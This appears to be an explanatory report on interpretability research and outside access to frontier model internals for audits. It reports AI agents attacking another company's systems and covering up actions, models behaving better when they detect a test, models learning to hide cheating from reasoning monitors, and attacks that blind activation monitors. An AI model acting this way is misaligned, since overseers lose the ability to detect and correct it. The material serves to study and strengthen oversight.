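# Oversight of AI Model Internals and Shared Interpretability Research: Institutional Forms

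## What are model internals, and who can examine them?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, a little at a time, until it predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules by which it picks its next word. Later rounds of training adjust the same numbers so that the program answers questions and carries out tasks. These numbers, and the further numbers that the program computes from them while it runs, are the model's internals. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals as well as its answers.

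For most frontier models (the most capable of their time), only the developer, the company that trained the model, has the numbers inside it and decides who else may look at them. This arrangement came under public scrutiny after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a coding benchmark, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic then promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern the evaluators' work.

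### One prompt, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, handles a range of simple tasks. One task is to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Engineers call this running total the residual stream because each layer adds to it and never overwrites it, as velocityeleven explains in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Attention components carry information from one position to another,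 for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the question. Other components work on one position at a time, and that is roughly where the program looks up stored associations.

All these intermediate numbers are activations. The weights are the numbers that the program multiplies them by, and unlike activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next. A single neuron, the simplest unit, computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are incoming activations, the w's are weights, b is a fixed offset that training also sets, and f is a simple function that roughly lets large positive sums through and flattens the rest. After the last layer, the program computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token to output, in this case "Austin".

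Gradients measure how quickly a chosen quantity, such as the probability of "Austin", would change if any one weight or activation increased slightly. Training consists largely of computing the gradient of the model's prediction error and moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers that error. Evaluators can also use gradients to search for wording that makes a model fail, which is much more efficient than guessing.

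A developer can print out every one of these numbers, but they come without labels because, as Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher whom Ingram quotes, put it, "we didn't go in there and set the knobs". Researchers at first hoped to find one neuron per concept, such as a cat neuron or a bread neuron, but according to the blog Astral Codex Ten they soon turned to combinations instead. In the blog's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so someone who watches only neuron 1 cannot tell a cat from a chair. With 10,000 neurons, there are about 50 million possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

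### Putting labels on the numbers

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher records a model's activations while it processes many texts about cats and many about other things, then finds the direction in activation space that best separates the two sets. For a new text, a weighted sum of the activations measures how far they lie along that direction. The same method works for concepts such as lying or "this is a test".

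A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Researchers do not have to name a concept beforehand. They name each feature after reading the texts that activate it, though some names turn out to fit badly.

Circuit tracing links features into a sequence of steps. In the Dallas example, the researchers found features for "Dallas is in Texas" that connected to a separate concept, "the capital of Texas is Austin". This is evidence that the model had not merely memorised the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this work takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

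Steering means changing activations while the model runs. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended on the Texas features, whereas a probe can show only that some information is present in the activations.

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the model's output, not its internals. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that researchers from several developers want to monitor it for signs of intended misbehaviour. However, the model produces the chain of thought token by token, just as it produces the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text matches the underlying computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the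 model sometimes described a calculation that they could find no trace of inside it.

Access to chains of thought raises much the same disputes as access to internals, because developers often show outsiders a summary and withhold the raw text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained raw chains of thought from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under a special arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Editing the text requires further permission, which ordinary customers do not have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo, a firm that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to remove remarks about being in a test from a model's reasoning and see whether its behavior changed.

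### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box, for information about how a developer made and used the model. Each kind of access can help answer questions that the kind in the row above leaves unsettled.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | A question it can answer |
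|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs | Does the model give bomb-making instructions when a prompt spells out "bomb" in code? |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability of each token | How likely is a harmful answer that never turned up in the test? |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to alter them | Does the model behave worse when the evaluator suppresses its internal signal of being in a test? |
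| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs and staff knowledge | Did the developer train the model to make its reasoning look legible? |

Take the grey-box question first. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 200 answers has a 98% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read token probabilities multiplies them along the harmful answer and gets its probability directly, without waiting for it to occur. (This works for one exact wording at a time, so it does not remove the need to guess what the harmful answer might be.)

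Evaluators may need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being evaluated, and they may not mention this in their text. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, using probes and a tool that translates activations into text. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that awareness of a test appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits, and only in the text in 0.8%. An evaluator given a few selected activations might be able to detect such awareness. But Anthropic also suppressed the signal and, as Apollo Research notes, found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. To run that experiment, an evaluator has to be able to change the activations as well as read them.

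Outside-the-box information is separate from the other three forms, not a level above them, because someone can have all of a model's weights without knowing how its developer trained it. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work. Its evidence included architectural information showing that these models could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR could run experiments on how misleading the reasoning was, but it had to rely on the developers to learn what they had intended.

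The labels are less settled than they appear in the table. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class access to raw chains of thought as black-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, class it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) under grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for something close to white-box. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues keep them separate. A reader therefore learns rather little from a company's announcement of "white-box access" until the company lists the operations it permits.

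Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is a form of structured access, which lets people analyze a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights.

### Who holds what

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box, regulators grey-box or white-box, and outside researchers and ordinary users black-box. In practice, access in 2026 is less consistent than this.

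Every frontier developer now has a team that studies what its own models are doing, according to Axios. Such a team can work on models that the public has never seen. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's testing) has sections on measuring and inhibiting the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this white-box work itself and chose to report it.

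Invited evaluators have usually had much less access. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought, and give them days for work that needs weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators get more. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking, which are copies saved before the final version, and also offered "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Both let evaluators test more, but they still see only the models' outputs.

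In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. Most of that is outside-the-box information, which very few outsiders had seen before. Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the announced task of analysing internals. None of the four can see everything an employee can. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that outsiders cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic has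 promised access comparable to an employee's and named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Government institutes resemble invited evaluators in that they rely on developers' consent. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers. AISI says it has had in-depth access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including non-public tooling and details of safeguards. The companies granted this access voluntarily, and it is more than most outsiders get.

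Academics can have complete white-box access today without asking anyone if they study an open-weight model, such as Llama 4, Qwen or DeepSeek, whose weights anyone may download. Google DeepMind has also released a large open set of interpretability tools. Businesses can have white-box access to open-weight models too. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes white-box monitoring of AI agents that run on these models, and contrasts it with closed models, whose customers must rely on the provider. However, downloaded weights do not come with the training records, and a result about an open model may not hold for a closed one trained differently.

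The public can see only a model's outputs and whatever its developer publishes, which may contain little detail. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a 0 on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models, because the company had offered only a general sentence about public, partner and user sources.

### Research, inspection and disclosure

Institutions that deal with model internals may govern research, inspection or disclosure, but power over one of these does not give an institution power over the others.

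Research on internals produces methods and general knowledge. For example, AISI lists the lack of any reliable technique for intervening in a model's internal representations as an open research problem, and asks whether such techniques could detect and prevent evaluation awareness. Researchers can work on this with any model available to them, including an old or open-weight one. Governing research means deciding what to fund and which methods, data and models to share.

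Inspection applies those methods to a particular model to answer a question about it, such as whether to release it or why it attacked another company's servers. The inspector needs access to that model rather than an open substitute, in time for the answer to affect the decision, and may also need earlier checkpoints to see when a behaviour arose.

Disclosure terms determine who learns the results of an inspection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's inspection of internals is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. According to the same account, Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's agreements in early 2026 gave the companies no veto over its public report, but each company could remove its own non-public information before publication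 or leave the exercise without any announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms it negotiated with OpenAI, which may redact evidence from Apollo's findings but must let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. A developer can also disclose results without an outside inspector, as in the Mythos Preview system card, but readers then have to rely on the developer's account.

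## Can interpretability research alone show what an advanced model will do?

As of December 2026, interpretability research alone cannot show what an advanced model will do, and few interpretability researchers claim that it can. They disagree about how close it could come. Some expect to find most of a model's dangerous tendencies before release by reading its internals, while others expect to find some without ever knowing how many they missed. An overseer who could trust a scan of a model's internals would need little else from the developer, but for now overseers also need behavioural tests, training records and monitoring after release.

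### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Behavioural tests have a weakness, he argues, because asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be worth something, but nobody should rely on it. Similarly, testers can find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying them. Someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous things the model knows.

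Amodei wants a check-up for AI models that would very likely reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct any faults they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment.

He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the MRI might arrive years after the models for which it is most needed.

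Amodei's evidence was the speed of recent progress. Researchers had gone from finding a handful of readable neurons to finding more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had then traced circuits such as the one that links Dallas to Austin. Amplifying one feature made a version of Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations, so at least some features affect what a model does. However, Amodei thought that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected to find millions.

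Even this case does not imply that interpretability research would be enough by itself. The 2027 goal covers "most" problems, and Amodei meant the scan to work alongside other techniques for training and aligning models. If Anthropic fully met the goal, an overseer would still need other evidence about the remaining problems.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Amodei recalled that when his colleagues first looked inside language models, the vast majority of neurons seemed to be an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives this explanation. If it is right, studying neurons one at a time will not work, and researchers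 must first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

Nick Cammarata helped establish that view and now rejects it. He works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that also takes part in OpenAI's embedded evaluations. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, reinterprets the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, a neuron in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

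Cammarata found similar cases in language models. One neuron fires on "iy", on "diy" and on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron first responds to one thing and comes to respond to related things as training continues. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him describing another neuron, which fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

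Cammarata's headline figures depend on counting each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. When a neuron in a modern language model fires, it adds *a* × **w** to the residual stream, the running total that passes through the layers, where *a* is the neuron's activation and **w** is a fixed vector. A positive activation pushes the model towards whatever **w** promotes, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

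Many readers compared the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI and could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. thezvi warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since the model, the unit and the pass mark all differ. A closer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, took a random sample of 500 and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. (With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about four percentage points.)

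The share of neurons that count as "understood" depends heavily on the pass mark. In the 2023 work, an AI system wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored it by how closely the activations it implied matched the real ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the network, had explanations with a correlation of at least 0.8. The share for this model is therefore 0.3%, 1.7% or 70%, depending on who measures it and with what tools.

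Cammarata's result on image recognition is easier to draw conclusions from because it is closer to a controlled experiment. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. With later improvements in network design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is good evidence that poor design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that network, but weaker evidence about language models.

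Other groups have also found support for using neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so tracing a circuit through neurons does not require far more parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In one of its experiments, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

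Anthropic published its contribution on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but anyone who looks only at the inputs will see two unrelated topics. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

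Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure is not comparable to Cammarata's 90% because it covers only unrelated concepts contributed at the same moment. A neuron that promoted one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not be counted.

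Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is unconvinced and called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. In his view, the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The results from Anthropic and from Arora and colleagues make it harder to attribute the whole finding to that interest. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the developers knows whether the finding extends to closed models with unpublished designs.

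Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He hopes that understanding will build on itself, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece in place limits where the others can go. He also raises the idea that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels it "highly speculative."

### Why readable parts may not be enough

Nanda objects in Hindustan Times that even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, this would not guarantee a complete picture. To take a silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of them, not counting larger groups, and a description of each neuron on its own would not cover what these combinations do.

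Nanda had made a broader argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's essay. He agreed that a deceptive model can fake good behaviour, but rejected the common conclusion that only an inspection of its internals can be trusted. Interpretability tools make errors and leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have looked for the wrong thing. He recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several, each with different weaknesses.

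The record of sparse autoencoders gave him good reason for caution. In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind reported trying to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes did better, especially on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by Chris Potts of Stanford. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

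Sparse autoencoders can find features that make sense to people even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Such a feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept it seems to represent, or that the model uses it.

Much of Amodei's optimism in 2025 rested on sparse autoencoders, and that part of his case has held up least well. The return to neurons offers a way around the problem because it needs no second network, but so far units that are easier to read have not made better detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them to detect it. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more competitive at steering models, which they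 did about as well as trained methods.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress empirically. Lindsey (2026) later described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned intentions that a model never puts into words.

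This makes it unlikely that anyone will finish reverse-engineering a frontier model before overseers need answers about it. That does not mean Anthropic has abandoned Amodei's 2027 goal, since a developer might detect most problems without understanding the whole model, just as doctors used aspirin long before they knew how it worked.

Two deeper gaps remain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose many authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, METR and MIT, treats even the question of how to divide a network into parts as unsettled. A model may also use concepts that people do not have. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have concentrated on concepts that humans readily understand and have hardly explored the others. Deception is a human concept, and Cammarata suspects that what people call deception is built from many smaller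 pieces inside a model, so he would rather map the whole network than search for deception directly. Nanda's team would rather start with the problem they want to solve. Neither approach has yet produced a method that can certify a frontier model as honest.

### What developers checked before release

Developers already use model internals in pre-release testing, and their system cards show what this adds. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often said during tests that it seemed to be in one. Researchers found directions in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they suppressed these directions while the model ran, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became moderately more common.

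The experiment changed how much weight the model's good scores could bear, since part of its good behaviour depended on detecting the test. It left two things unknown. Suppressing a signal may not remove all of it, so the model's behaviour when it fully believes a situation is real could be worse than the experiment showed. On the other hand, interfering with activations can damage a model in unrelated ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour might come from the damage. (Researchers can check for this by suppressing random directions of the same size and comparing the results.)

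Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview and also compared the two ways of detecting awareness of a test, reading the model's text and examining its activations. In 0.8% of turns, the model mentioned the test openly in its text but the internal tools did not register this awareness. Anthropic could count these misses because it had the text to compare. It had no such check on the 6.5% of turns where only the activations showed awareness, and it could not count the turns in which both methods missed it.

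The written reasoning of more recent models is less informative. Lindsey notes the system card's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that monitors can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it was, because more of the reasoning may now be unwritten. These findings make the need for a good internal monitor more urgent, but they do not show what the unwritten reasoning contains or that such a monitor exists.

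### From "we found nothing" to "nothing is there"

If a developer searches a model's internals for deception and finds none, how strongly this suggests that the model is not deceptive depends on how likely the search was to find deception if it was there. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful tendency. If the search would find such a tendency half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the search could never have found it, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how long the researchers spent searching.

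That detection rate is hard to establish. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults in models and measuring how often investigators find them, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training.

The faulty inference can occur in "unlearning", in which developers retrain a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then test it with questions on the subject. If the model now gets them wrong, they may conclude that the knowledge has gone. Shone and Dunlap examined models retrained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Inc. Russia reports that in 14 of 23 models, the probabilities inside the model still favoured the right answer on most of the questions it used to get right, even though standard tests suggested that the knowledge had nearly vanished. Some of the retraining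 stopped the model from forming the right answer, and some suppressed the answer in the last stages of processing. The researchers changed a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and partly restored what the model had seemed to forget.

Interpretability succeeded here because examining the internals revealed knowledge that behavioural tests had missed. But examining internals could also miss a mechanism this small. A few dozen neurons out of 460,000 is roughly 0.01% of the network. The 2–4% of poles that Cammarata does not yet understand is hundreds of times larger, so it could easily contain a mechanism of that size. This particular test did not find the knowledge in the other nine models, but that does not prove that unlearning worked in them.

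Rare behaviour makes the problem worse even for neurons that researchers think they understand. An appendix to the work by Tigges and colleagues describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode, for tornadoes. A description based on ordinary examples could easily miss that mode, and could just as easily miss a rare mode that matters to safety.

### A deception probe in numbers

An alarm can be as hard to interpret as a clean result is to trust. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it is run on a million answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, it will flag about 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones.

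| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Probe stays silent | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *s* the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches and *f* the share of honest answers that it flags, the fraction of alarms that are true is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When deception is rare, *f* affects this fraction far more than *s* does. Catching every deceptive answer would raise it only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be true, the probe would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 honest answers.

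Counting the alarms a model sets off over many answers is also a poor way to tell whether it deceives. Over 10,000 answers, a completely honest model would set off about 100 alarms, and a model that deceives once in 10,000 answers would set off about 101. Chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way. Telling the two models apart with reasonable confidence (three standard deviations) would take about ten million answers, and the evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate on honest answers almost exactly.

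The probe is still useful because it narrows a million answers to about 10,000 for further checking, including 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would flag about 190 of those answers, and nearly half of them, about 90, would be deceptive. The gain depends on that independence, so a second probe trained on the same examples would add much less than a different kind of check, such as comparing the model's claims with logs of its actions. This arithmetic is the best argument for Nanda's layers of defence.

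All these figures assume that the 95% catch rate holds for the deception that actually occurs. Researchers train a probe on examples they can label, often lies they told the model to tell. If the model represents lies it tells on its own differently, the real catch rate could be anything.

### What happens when a developer trains against the signal

If a developer has a working probe for lying, they could use it in training and penalise the model whenever the probe fires. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the penalty, so the model may stop lying, or it may continue to lie with activations that the probe does not detect.

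The second way is often available because a simple probe reads only one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the penalty depends only on that reading. The same information can move to other directions, where the penalty does not apply. Afterwards the probe detects nothing in either case, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Experiments have produced this kind of evasion. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could optimise a model's inputs to reduce the detection rate of monitors of its activations from 100% to 0%, while the jailbreaks still succeeded 90% of the time. Training can apply the same pressure to a model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in written reasoning. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about them.

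Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Intentional Design*, the company compares ordinary training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror and proposes using interpretability to guide a model while it learns. According to a summary of an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, probes kept "frozen" during training reduced a model's false statements without teaching it to evade them. However, training can still change the model's activations in ways that a frozen probe misses. A stronger safeguard is to run the probe on an untouched copy of the model as it reads the new model's text, because training then cannot alter the activations that the probe measures.

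False statements are also an easier case for testing a probe, because a developer can check whether a claim is true and so find out whether the probe still works. A hidden intention usually can't be checked this way, so a developer who has trained a model against the probe's signal may be unable to tell whether the model has lost the intention or learned to hide it from the probe.

Selection can do the same damage without any penalty. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, scans each one and releases a version that passes. If all 20 were deceptive and the scan had an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one passed would still be 64%. Amodei's cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again is open to this objection unless the developer keeps some tests out of the cycle and uses them only at the end. An outsider who receives a clean scan therefore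 needs to know whether the developer trained or selected the model on that scan, which can be found in the training records but not in the activations.

### Mechanism, behaviour and acceptability

Even if research overcame these problems and gave a correct account of every mechanism in a model, that account might not show what the model will do. Amodei mentions cellular automata as an example of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. Anyone can learn the rules, but for some automata the only known general way to find out what the grid will look like after a thousand steps is to run a thousand steps.

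An AI agent is harder to predict because much of its next step depends on input from users, web pages, error messages and other agents. testingthewaters similarly argues, about the neuron results, that how hard a model is to interpret depends on which prompts researchers study. People wanted interpretability partly because models behave in new ways in new situations, but nobody has yet collected the prompts from those situations.

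Explaining a model's action afterwards is easier than predicting it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The investigators know what the model did, can rerun the same prompt and can ask a narrow question, such as whether the model represented the target as real. Someone trying to forecast the next incident has neither the action nor the prompt. Good explanations of past incidents may suggest where to look, but they don't show that researchers can predict new ones.

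Knowing what a model will do does not settle whether its behaviour is acceptable. One example is the neuron that promotes "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that security staff use to find weak passwords in their own company and thieves use to break into other people's accounts. A complete account of the neuron explains how the model produces the program's name, and a good forecast would give the probability that the model helps a particular user run it. Whether it should help depends on whose passwords they are and what the owner has agreed to. Similarly, the probe's rate of 5 missed deceptive answers in a million may be tolerable in a tool that suggests recipes but intolerable in an agent that controls a power station, so somebody has to decide which risks other people should bear.

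## How much does access to internals improve an audit?

Access to a model's internals helps an audit a great deal when the model's outputs do not contain the answer to the auditor's question, and it often adds little when they do. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues reported this claim in their 2024 paper on audits, called it unsubstantiated, and argued that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot carry out a rigorous audit. Experiments since then have not fully supported either position.

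### The case against black-box audits

The main problem Casper and colleagues describe is the number of possible inputs. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so an auditor has to guess which prompts to try and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on some behaviour). Charnock and colleagues add that the results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses.

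A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those questions well and leave the underlying fault in place. And a black-box auditor sees only the finished product. If it refuses to help build a weapon, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. (The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.)

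People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to develop harmful prompts for an open model, then trying the same prompts on the closed models. Gradients are therefore powerful, but an auditor can sometimes use another model's. Fine-tuning, however, requires access to the model being audited. Training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out which abilities the safety training had only hidden.

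The argument from interpretability is weaker. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internals whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But the test will rarely give that result, because a capable model almost certainly keeps track of what its user has said, if only to hold a coherent conversation. Finding this information with a probe does not show that the model panders.

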